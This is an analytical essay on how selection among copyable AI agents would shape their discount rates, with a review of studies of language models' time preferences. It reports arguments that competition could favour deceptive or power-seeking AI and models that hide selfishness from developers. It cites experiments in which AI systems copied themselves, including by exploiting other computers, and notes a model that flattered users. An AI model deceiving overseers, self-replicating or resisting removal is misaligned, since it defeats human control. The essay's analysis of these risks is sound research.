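An effect closer to the growth term appears between rounds of copying. Agents that improve early replace those that would have improved later, much as early breeders outgrow late ones. But this favours fast learning over the course of training rather than a preference for early rewards within a game, so it affects γ only to the extent that a shorter horizon makes an agent learn faster.

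Meta-gradients and Agent57's selector are further from natural selection than population-based training is, because a single agent changes its γ in response to its own results, and no agents are copied or discarded. The nearest biological equivalent is an animal that has inherited the ability to adjust its patience to circumstances, though in the agent's case people designed the adjustment and chose the score that guides it.

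## Time preference under selection among agents that can be copied

Population-based training copies each new agent whole from a single parent. In *Evolved Preferences*, an email to an online discussion group, the economist Robin Hanson (1997) argued that descendants who reproduce this way should evolve to be much more patient than people. He started from the result that sexual reproduction favours discounting by a factor of two per generation. He credited that result to Hansson and Stuart, but the factor and the age pattern he described match Rogers's 1994 paper.

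For asexual reproduction, Hanson relied on a 1992 paper by Lawrence Blume and David Easley about competition between investors. In his summary, selection favours investors who discount the future as little as possible and whose beliefs are close to the truth. They also value each doubling of wealth equally, which makes them averse to risk. Hanson expected such investors to prevail as people found ways to exchange information without sex.

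Someone in the group asked whether the difference came from sexual reproduction or mortality. Hanson said sexual reproduction, because selection does not act against an individual's death if it makes room for another with the same inherited traits. He thought the same analysis would probably hold for clones, immortals and offspring designed by their parents.

Peter McCluskey objected that DNA had always been able to reproduce asexually, and that sex had evolved despite its drawbacks because it produces better adaptation. Hanson replied that people can now make long-term investments other than children, which gives selection more opportunity to favour patience. He added that people can now also pass on useful information without sex, and that AIs and uploads (human minds running as software) might buy and sell designs for their own components.

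Hanson also separated values from beliefs. An agent does better if it takes its beliefs from many sources, but the argument for patience concerns only values. An AI could therefore learn from many others and still pass on its own patience unchanged.

### Sex and ageing together

In one of his later blog posts on the subject, *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson asks why families, firms and nations do not save more. Returns on investment have long exceeded economic growth, so a patient group could buy influence over the future cheaply. One explanation is that genes still control culture and impose their discount factor of two per generation. Hanson prefers the explanation that cultures have not yet found reliable ways to make long-term plans. The correction by Robson and Szentes also counts against the genetic explanation, since the factor of two does not determine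 market returns.

A commenter on the post raises a different objection, that ageing explains most discounting in both sexual and asexual creatures. On this view, people give to their children instead of their future selves because their future selves will be old.

Rogers's model partly supports the comment. In the simplified family, a woman's declining fertility made her discount the future more steeply in her twenties than relatedness alone would have. Relatedness also matters only if she has to hand her savings to someone else, which she wouldn't have to do if she neither aged nor died.

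But an ageing parent with exact copies could give its savings to a young copy and lose nothing. The factor of two therefore requires both sexual reproduction and a saver who ages or dies. Hanson and the commenter each identified one of these conditions. Software agents that copy themselves exactly and do not age meet neither condition.

Valuing a copy as much as itself does not make an agent more patient in every choice. In the 2012 model by Robson and colleagues, sexual parents could be more patient than asexual ones about their own later food, because they put more into staying alive. An agent that values its copies equally has less reason to protect itself, and if it is less likely to survive, it should discount its own later opportunities more.

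### Growth and deletion

Hanson does not calculate a discount rate for copyable agents, so the figures below are illustrations that use invented numbers in the earlier formulas. They show what selection would favour if it acted on such agents, not whether it acts on today's AI systems.

With exact copies, relatedness is 1, so the term (ln 2)/T becomes (ln 1)/T, which is zero. Without ageing, an agent's prospects are the same at any age, so its discount rate is constant. The discount rate is therefore the basic result, ρ = g + μ, where μ is now the rate at which agents are deleted.

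Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, explain why both terms could be large. Software can reproduce exactly and quickly wherever there is hardware, and manufacturers can keep adding hardware while its output covers the cost. Until some other resource runs short, population changes that would take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of a human lifetime. Owners can also immediately replace a deleted mind with a mature copy of the newest edition, which may create economic pressure to delete obsolete minds often.

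Suppose the number of agents doubles every year, after allowing for deletions, and each agent faces deletion at a rate of 0.5 a year. About 39 per cent of them disappear each year. Growth is ln 2, or 0.69, so

ρ = 0.69 + 0.50 = 1.19 per year

An agent then needs 3.3 copies a year from now to make up for one copy today. If hardware is fixed, so that new copies only replace deleted ones, growth is zero, ρ is 0.50, and one copy today is worth 1.65 copies a year from now.

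These rates apply when the agent must survive to make the copies itself. If it instead leaves behind something that any of its copies can use, such as hardware, its own deletion does not matter. The deletion term then drops out of the rate, as mortality did for parents who save for heirs in Hansson and Stuart's model.

| | Benefit the agent must survive to use | Benefit any of its copies can use |
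|---|---|---|
| Numbers double every year | 1.19 | 0.69 |
| Hardware is fixed | 0.50 | 0 |

The zero matches Hanson's claim that asexual reproduction favours the greatest possible patience, regardless of mortality. The 0.50 next to it shows that the same agent can be impatient about its own opportunities but perfectly patient on behalf of its line (itself and all its copies).

### Why a high rate is compatible with long-term concern

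A discount rate of 1.19 a year is about twice the uncorrected average from experiments with people. An agent with this rate can still care about the distant future, because discounting for growth is the same as counting its share of the far-future population without a discount.

Suppose a line can put all its hardware into a chip factory that takes five years to build, and ordinary copying would multiply the line 32-fold in that time. The line should build the factory if the factory would multiply its hardware 40-fold, but should keep copying if the multiple is only 25. Even a line that cared only about the year 3000 would turn down the 25-fold factory, because copying brings more growth.

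Once hardware runs out, the same line should accept any safe investment that returns more than was put in, however long it takes. A line whose code fixed its discount rate at 0.69 would reject any investment that did not at least double each year, and its share would fall. Selection would therefore favour agents that care about their line's eventual share and work out the discount rate from the growth available.

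Hanson makes both parts of this argument in his emails. He remarked that the models predict growth "as fast as possible", which the patient immortals of science fiction lack. He also considered a civilisation that grows quickly at its frontier in space and slowly at its centre. The argument for patience does not depend on the local growth rate, so it applies in both places. If the two regions can contract with each other, investors at the centre will fund the best projects at the frontier, and wealth will grow at the same rate in both.

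Faster deletion need not raise the discount rate, just as an equal rise in death rates at every age need not. If deletion in the doubling example rises to 0.8 a year and copying continues at the same pace, growth falls to 0.39 and ρ stays at 1.19.

Obsolescence can, however, bring back something like ageing. Suppose hardware is fixed and owners delete agents at a rate of 0.1 in the first year after an edition's release, 0.5 in the second and 1.0 in the third. The agents should then become less patient about their own later copies each year, even though their code has not changed. A fresh copy of an old edition is as obsolete as the original, unlike a child, who starts life young whatever the parent's age.

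### Imperfect inheritance

An exact copy keeps its parent's patience only until someone retrains or modifies it. Let q be the probability that a successor keeps the disposition, and let T now be the time between one version and its successor. If an agent gives something up so that a successor can benefit, the sacrifice helps the disposition spread only if the successor still has it. This adds the following to the discount rate:

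−(ln q)/T

This is the relatedness term with q in place of r, and g must now be the growth rate of the agents that still have the disposition.

| Chance that a successor keeps the disposition | Time between generations | Added to ρ, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent, as for a rare human gene | 29 years | 0.02 |
| 99 per cent | 1 year | 0.01 |
| 99 per cent | 1 month | 0.12 |
| 90 per cent | 1 month | 1.26 |

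Small errors matter a great deal when generations are short. A line that replaces itself every month needs a q of about 99.8 per cent to keep this term as low as it is for human parents.

Hanson applied the same reasoning to memes, which are ideas and habits that pass from person to person. If a future host has only a 10 per cent chance of carrying a meme, selection should favour memes that make people even more impatient than genes do. With one transfer every 29 years, this term in the discount rate would be 7.9 per cent a year, compared with 2.4 per cent for genes.

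Like relatedness, the drift term cancels from some choices. An agent deciding whether to make a copy now or next year faces the same risk of drift either way. The term applies when the agent chooses between using something itself and leaving it to a successor.

Digital agents may be able to keep q close to 1. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, points out that error correction could preserve even complex values indefinitely, and that it may be possible to reset systems whose goals have drifted. But these safeguards use resources. In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests that agents who care less about their successors' values could gain an advantage by doing without them.

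Whether a line of agents would gain from safeguards depends on how much drift they prevent. Suppose that checking each year's successors lowers the line's annual growth rate from 0.69 to 0.68. If the checks stop 2 per cent of successors from losing the disposition each year, the disposition's growth rate is about 0.01 higher than without them. If they stop only 0.5 per cent, the disposition spreads more slowly than it would without them.

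### When all copies are retired together

In a large population, separate deletions average out, but an owner can also retire every copy of an edition on the same day. A disposition found only in that edition then disappears, however patient it was. Like the risk of extinction in Collins's example, this risk therefore adds nothing to the discount rate that selection favours, though an agent that makes plans may still take it into account.

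The result is different if many editions share the disposition and their owners retire them independently. Retirements then average out across editions, much as the destruction of single patches does in Sozou's model. With fixed hardware and a retirement rate of 0.2 a year for each edition, the discount rate is 0.2 on a benefit that only copies of the same edition can use. The rate is 0.7 on copies that an agent will make itself, because the agent must also avoid being deleted individually.

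A shutdown might also remove most copies of every edition but leave a few. Suppose numbers would otherwise double every year, but each year has a 1 in 4 chance of a purge that spares one copy in sixteen. A purge cancels four years of doubling and happens once every four years on average, so long-run growth is zero. By Robson and Samuelson's argument about shared disasters, the discount rate on an agent's own later copies is still 1.19, not the 0.50 that applies when hardware is fixed.

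Purges would also favour lines that keep some resources in reserve. Suppose a line can keep part of its resources offline, where they neither grow nor face purges, and can move resources in and out once a year. A line that uses everything for copying has zero long-run growth, while one that keeps 39 per cent offline, the best share in this example, grows by about 18 per cent a year. Hanson expected this aversion to risk to accompany patience. A type that cared only about its average number of copies would not have it.

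### Selection for long-run power

Several writers argue that prolonged competition would leave agents that care about the long run in control of the future. Christiano (2013) writes in *Why might the future be good?*, "What natural selection selects for is patience." On this view, patient investors end up with more of the wealth, and people who care about the future may have more children to influence it. Preferences about one's own near future eventually lose their influence.

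Christiano gives two reasons why this has not happened already. Animals, including people, mostly pursue nearby goals and do not work backwards from distant ones. People also cannot pass on their values reliably, because their children are very imperfect copies of them. Machine intelligence could let one generation set the values of the next directly, which would raise q in the formula above.

Hanson agrees about the direction of change but stresses how slow it has been. According to *Long Views Are Coming*, predators plan parts of a chase, farmers had to learn to plan for a year, and today's organisations can make modest plans for a few years. He expects competition to produce groups that can plan much further ahead and eventually make them dominant. *Long Views Are Competitive* adds that such planners will have to pay close attention to their rivals, because a firm with slightly higher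 costs than its competitors can expect to survive the next year but not the next few decades.

*On Evolved Values* makes the stronger prediction that our descendants, whether biological or artificial, will know that they simply want more descendants. Hanson argues that people's current jumble of desires worked in past environments, but that an explicit goal is a better guide in new ones.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested in an online discussion that selection ultimately favours caring only about long-run power. When challenged, he narrowed this to the claim that selection would not eliminate systems that care mostly about long-run power, because they can do whatever survival requires, but that other systems might survive too. If selection continued forever, he would expect every surviving system at least to act as if it sought long-run power.

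The narrower claim is easier to defend, because selection acts on what agents do and only indirectly on their motives. Christiano compares someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people and someone who wants to fill it with copies of themselves. Both should begin by gathering and defending resources. If patient planners with different goals act alike while competition lasts, selection can favour patience without favouring any particular goal. In that case, Hanson's stronger prediction does not follow, because agents that wanted something other than descendants could compete just as well.

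Carlsmith doubts that every goal is equally competitive. He imagines "locusts", agents that want only to spread as fast as possible. A locust would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, while an agent that wanted to use the galaxy would not. The two could not agree to stop the waste, because the locust does not regard it as waste. This matters only to the extent that burning resources speeds up expansion, which Carlsmith leaves open. A commenter on Christiano's post raises the more practical doubt that the stable planners people can build in time may be less efficient than rival designs.

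### Short races and an early end to competition

Another participant in Greenblatt's discussion objected that selection often eliminates those who pursue long-run power, because pursuing it often conflicts with surviving the short run. Greenblatt replied that an agent able to understand this argument would also take care of its short-term survival.

An example shows how far his reply holds. Two lines of agents, copiers and investors, start with one agent each while plenty of hardware is available. The copiers double every year. The investors make no copies for five years while they improve their methods, then triple every year.

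| Free hardware runs out after | Copiers | Investors | Copiers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1,024 | 243 | 81 per cent |
| 20 years | 1,048,576 | 14,348,907 | 7 per cent |

Greenblatt is right about agents that can forecast well, because investors who knew the hardware would last only ten years would start copying at once. But investors who wrongly expected it to last twenty would lose to copiers that never looked ahead. Selection can therefore favour agents with no concern for the long run while resources are open and nobody knows how long they will last.

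The copiers' lead may not last. If competition continues after the hardware is full and the investors grow 2 percentage points a year faster, the investors catch up after about 72 years. But if each side can hold its hardware securely, the copiers keep their 81 per cent.

Assadi thinks three conditions could stop competition from determining the future: secure possession, a world government that bans practices that give a competitive advantage, and strong coordination between independent powers. Assadi does not estimate how likely these are, but argues that people should be very confident that humanity will choose its own future only if they are very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold. Hanson also thinks that only stopping evolution would keep competition from determining the future, but that the government needed to stop it would risk a slow decline.

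Exact copying could help to end selection on time preference. Assadi suggests that AI systems whose goals stay constant could enforce rules and preserve a civilisation's values indefinitely. Selection also needs variation, and if every copy keeps its disposition exactly, competition can only change the proportions of dispositions that already exist. Once agents with a single disposition control all the hardware, their discount rate stays fixed, even if a different rate would have done better.

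## Whether selection acts on present AI systems, and for what time horizon

The rates worked out for copyable agents matter in practice only if something selects among such agents. The biologist Richard Lewontin summarised natural selection as needing variation, inheritance and differences in how often variants get copied. AI systems already meet all three conditions in their weakest form. Companies offer models that behave differently, reuse the data, code and methods behind earlier models to build new ones, and run more copies of the models that people want.

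It is less clear what this selection acts on. When demand for a model rises, its developer runs more copies, but the copies are identical. New dispositions appear when the developer trains a successor, which inherits only what the developer carries over. Revenue from a popular model may therefore fund a successor that behaves quite differently. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, quotes Eric Drexler's view that selection in AI development operates on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems that face pressure to survive.

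### Competition among developers

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that competition among companies and armed forces already amounts to natural selection, and that it will favour selfish AI systems. His argument, which Boudry and Friederich (2024) set out and answer in *The Selfish Machine?*, is that competitors adopt the most effective agents they can get, and give them more freedom because supervision is slow and costly. Agents that deceive, gain power or have weak moral limits will often be more effective, so they spread. Selection can favour animals that help relatives or partners who help in return, but Hendrycks doubts that either mechanism would protect people from systems much more capable than they are. AI generations are also short, so the change could be fast.

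"Selfish" here describes behaviour and implies no conscious intent. The argument gives no discount rate, since a selfish agent can be patient or impatient.

Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions. People killed or did not breed dogs that attacked them, and most breeds became meek. Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, and Boudry and Friederich argue that only blind selection tends to produce selfishness. Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. By that test AI systems are domesticated, because GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild.

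Domestication does not guarantee safety, as fighting dogs show, and competition can produce results that no competitor wanted. Boudry and Friederich point out that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite competition, because customers and regulators demanded it. The comparison with AI works best for failures that people see quickly, such as plane crashes. If a model's advice turns out badly after three years, the customer may not remember which model gave it.

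### What breeders can see

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels separate "breeder" settings, where people control copying, from "ecosystem" settings, where AI systems copy themselves and nobody sets the selection criteria. They think current methods are moving towards the ecosystem setting. Boudry writes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that their main objection to comparing AI systems with livestock is that farmers select for traits such as milk or fur, which do not affect their control over the animal, while developers select for intelligence, which does affect their control over the AI.

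Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that developers can judge a complex system only by its outward behaviour, and so may miss rare but disastrous failures. For example, if a system fails badly in one task in 100,000, a test of 10,000 tasks has a 90 per cent chance of finding no failures. Over a million tasks in use, the system would fail about ten times.

Boudry answers that dog breeders also selected on outward behaviour, without knowing about genes. But a breeder could watch a dog for years before breeding from it, while a developer that replaces its models every year has to decide much sooner.

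The two sides also disagree about deception. A system that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness, but Boudry and Friederich object that such a system would already be selfish, so its deception cannot explain how selection made it selfish. Müller and colleagues reply that deception could come from training and still give a system leverage over people. Boudry answers, more strongly, that how well a deployed model deceives has no effect on its future propagation. This seems too strong. If misleading answers please customers, and the developer trains the next model to please them in the same way, the tendency spreads even though the model that started it gains nothing.

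### Who chooses, and when they judge

Several groups influence which models developers copy. Users judge a reply within seconds or minutes, while businesses can compare costs and results over months. Developers rely largely on tests to decide which version to release, and they also choose which one to build on. Müller and colleagues, quoted by Boudry, warn that later choices can undo earlier ones: a developer may select for obedience, while a platform that uses the model selects for engagement, and the market rewards whoever releases first.

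Boudry replies that selection by many people is still human selection, and that thousands of breeders with different tastes produced many kinds of dog. This answers the claim that selection has become blind. But if most selectors share a short horizon, they will still push in the same direction without meaning to.

Users campaigned to keep GPT-4o when OpenAI planned to withdraw it. A critic quoted by VentureBeat said that training on human feedback had made the model flatter users and reinforce their delusions, and that users resisted its retirement because it had become so good at catering to their preferences. If he is right, judging replies one at a time favoured a trait that pleased users immediately and harmed them later.

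### How long a model stays in service

Developers publish retirement dates for their models, and many model names contain a date close to release. The table combines both kinds of date, taken from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and from OpenAI and Google.

| Model | Release or date in name | Retirement date | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
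| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, first version listed | August 2024 | January 2027 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | January 2027 | 21 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, first version | May 2024 | May 2025 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | June 2026 | 16 |

The eleven retired Claude models with a date in their names had a median service life of 14 months, with a range of 12 to 25 months. Anthropic promises about a year of service for its newest models.

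Retiring models causes very little selection. Anthropic says that it retires models to free capacity for new ones, so it retires good models as well as bad ones. It has also committed to preserving the weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, and hopes to make old models public again. Selection depends more on which dispositions the developer carries over to the successor. If a successor has a 50% chance of keeping a disposition, and a generation lasts 14 months, the drift term from the last section adds 0.59 a year to the discount rate on benefits left to successors.

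A model's service life limits which consequences of its work can affect whether customers choose it. Suppose a coding model can make a quick repair in one hour or a careful one in three. The quick repair has a 50 per cent chance of failing after 18 months, and fixing the failure takes ten hours, so the quick repair takes six hours on average, twice as long as the careful one. But customers who judge the model over 14 months see one hour against three, and prefer the model that makes quick repairs.

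A fixed cut-off like this differs from exponential discounting because it counts hours spent after 13 months in full and ignores those spent after 15. If customers instead moved on at random, after 14 months on average, they would in effect discount at a rate of 0.86 a year. The quick repair would then appear to take 2.4 hours, still less than three.

A developer that outlasts its models can consider longer-term results. If repairs made by earlier models start failing and customers blame the company, it has a reason to train later models to be more careful. It can also test in advance whether repairs will last. Unless developers measure what happens later, selection on models rewards results within about a year, and often within minutes.

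Judging models over a short period rewards whatever looks good within that period, and patient advice often does. For example, advice to save for retirement can please a user today. Selection over short periods therefore need not favour models that sound impatient.

### A faster search for the wrong thing

Better methods of search do not correct a short-sighted test. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare natural selection with systems that pass on what they have learned, and with agents that generate variants of themselves and keep the best. In their model, everyone in a generation faces the same conditions, which suit one of two actions. Only individuals who choose the right action reproduce. If the first action is right with probability p, and a fraction f of a lineage chooses it, long-run growth is highest when f equals p. Any other f costs the lineage

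p ln(p/f) + (1−p) ln[(1−p)/(1−f)]

in growth per generation.

Suppose the two actions are quick work and durable work, and quick work is right in 70 per cent of generations. A lineage that divides its effort equally grows by 8 per cent less per generation than one that puts 70 per cent into quick work. Suppose also that an evaluator who overlooks late failures sets the target for quick work at 90 per cent. As the equally divided lineage moves towards that target, its measured score rises throughout, but its growth rises only until quick work takes 70 per cent of its effort, and then falls. At 90 per cent, it grows by 14 per cent less per generation than the lineage at 70 per cent.

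Lo and Zhao prove that when agents are selected for the wrong target, generating more variants only gets them there sooner. Natural selection on actual outcomes can eventually correct the error, but perhaps slowly. Their model does not cover time preference, but it can be applied to a short-sighted evaluator. Applied this way, the result suggests that lengthening the evaluation period would encourage long-term behaviour more than improving the search would.

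In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents modify their own code, and the successful variants produce further variants. Boudry considers this breeding because people chose the coding tests that decide which agents succeed. Those tests also determine how far into the future an agent's results count toward its success.

### Personalities that spread as files

Copying might escape these choices even if no model leaves its developer's computers. In 2026, people concerned with AI safety discussed agent "personalities", which are sets of files and prompts that tell a general-purpose model how to behave and what to pursue. A personality can spread when people or agents copy the text, and change when someone edits it. Personalities that are copied more often become more common, whether or not anyone intends it. Unlike a virus, an agent can also deliberately redesign its own files.

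Under the basic result, ρ = g + μ, rapid copying would favour a short horizon. If copies of a personality doubled every week, g alone would be 36 per year, so a copy made today would be worth two made next week. Selection would at first reward rapid spread. Once the personality had reached all the available hosts, growth would stop and lasting longer before deletion would matter more. The personality would still depend on models that others run, which a developer could change or withdraw.

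Trying to remove AI agents could select for those that are harder to remove, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Müller and colleagues raised this problem for self-copying AI in general, and Boudry agrees. He expects a contest that neither side wins permanently, like the one between computer viruses and security software.

Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and in which they copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities. The experiments show that copying is possible, but selection also requires copies that differ, persist and copy themselves again. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, therefore propose measurable thresholds for judging when a deployment can evolve. They would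 assess the system around a model as well as the model itself.

### Choices between sooner and later money

Researchers have measured language models' time preference mostly with questions written for people. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums later, to find the later sum that each model valued as much as the $1,000. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbola, and hyperbolas fitted larger models' answers better than smaller models'. The paper interprets this as considerable weight on the future, but that weight depends on the curve's steepness as well as its shape. For example, a hyperbolic discounter with a discount parameter k of 1 per month values money a year away at only a thirteenth of the same sum now.

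In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a 27-question test designed for people. The models' discount rate, k, was below 0.005 per day, three to eight times lower than the 0.013 of human controls. At these rates, money loses half its value after 77 days for the people and after roughly 230 to 620 days for the models.

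The models' discount rate, averaged over the first year, is between 47 and 95 per cent. On the same measure, the uncorrected average from the human experiments that Matousek and colleagues collected is about 59 per cent, so whether the models look unusually patient may depend on which human control group they are compared with. The last section's rates for copied agents were invented, so any overlap with these figures is a coincidence.

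Other studies suggest that a single discount rate often fits the answers poorly. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compares seven models with people in 53 countries and places the models towards the patient end. But four of the models had a discount factor above 1, which means they would accept less money in order to receive it later. Someone who can keep cash has no reason to do that.

The tests in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) used delayed rewards of about $25, $55 and $85. A consistent chooser should wait more often when the delayed reward is larger, and less often when the delay is longer. Most models, including several that reason before answering, did not show this pattern.

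*EconEvals* (2025) asked models to choose for a user between $100 now and another sum later. Each question was repeated 20 times, with the order of the options reversed in half the repetitions. Over a one-year delay, Claude 4.5 Sonnet was more patient and more consistent than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because the questions were worded so that the money belonged to the user, the answers may show what a model advises rather than what it would pursue itself.

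### Deadlines and marshmallows

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models' choices fit a stated purpose. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller sum would arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, a small model, still chose the larger sum about half the time, and its answer depended largely on the order of the options. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones chose correctly in 95 to 100 per cent of cases, and some of the smaller of these relied on a simple rule that failed at longer horizons.

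An experiment modelled on the marshmallow test comes closer to measuring behaviour over time. In *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026) ran Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 19,200 times. At each of 20 steps, the agent received a message with the number of minutes elapsed and chose to eat or wait. Eating earned one point and ended the run, while waiting to the end earned two.

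About 76 per cent of agents waited to the end, and half of the rest ate at the first step. The odds of eating at any given step were 66 times as high for an agent told to be a child as for one told to be an adult. Agents also ate more often when they could see others' choices or had to question themselves before deciding. When agents were assigned neither an age nor a liking for sweets, nearly all of them waited.

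No real time passed between the steps, and waiting required no work. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a model that gives patient answers about money will also work an extra day on a task to prevent a failure next year. To test that, researchers would need to give the same models both the questions and long tasks in which the benefits of careful work come late.

### Imitation or selection

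Assigned characters affect a model's choices as one would expect from imitation. Human writing includes descriptions of impulsive children, and a model trained on it can imitate them. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reports an exchange in which a model chose 17 cents in one week over 20 cents in four weeks, but waited when the earlier sum was 16 cents. This implies a discount rate of between 280 and 390 per cent a year. The model's explanation was that its choice reflected a common human pattern, and it mentioned hyperbolic discounting. But the explanation gave the extra wait as one week in one place and three in another, so it is poor evidence of how the model made the choice.

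Models that imitate human text may express more patience than the average person shows, because their training data includes textbooks and financial advice that recommend it. Developers then train the models to be helpful, which may favour the same recommendations. Some of the human patience in the text may have evolved, but a model that repeats it is imitating human writing and has not acquired a discount rate suited to its own copying and deletion.

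AI models' time preferences are also not very stable. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that reasoning before answering made one model more impatient and a larger one more patient. They could also shift Qwen3-4B's choices towards earlier or later outcomes by altering its internal activity while it ran. Selection can act only weakly on patience that changes this easily with the setting, unless developers or users keep the setting the same.

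Training selects in a limited sense, because it keeps changes to a model that improve its score. The newer Claude's greater patience could have come from this selection, from better arithmetic, or from different training text. To show that competition among models selects for patience, researchers would need evidence, which the questionnaires don't provide, that patient models gain more users or successors than otherwise similar impatient ones and that those successors are also patient.
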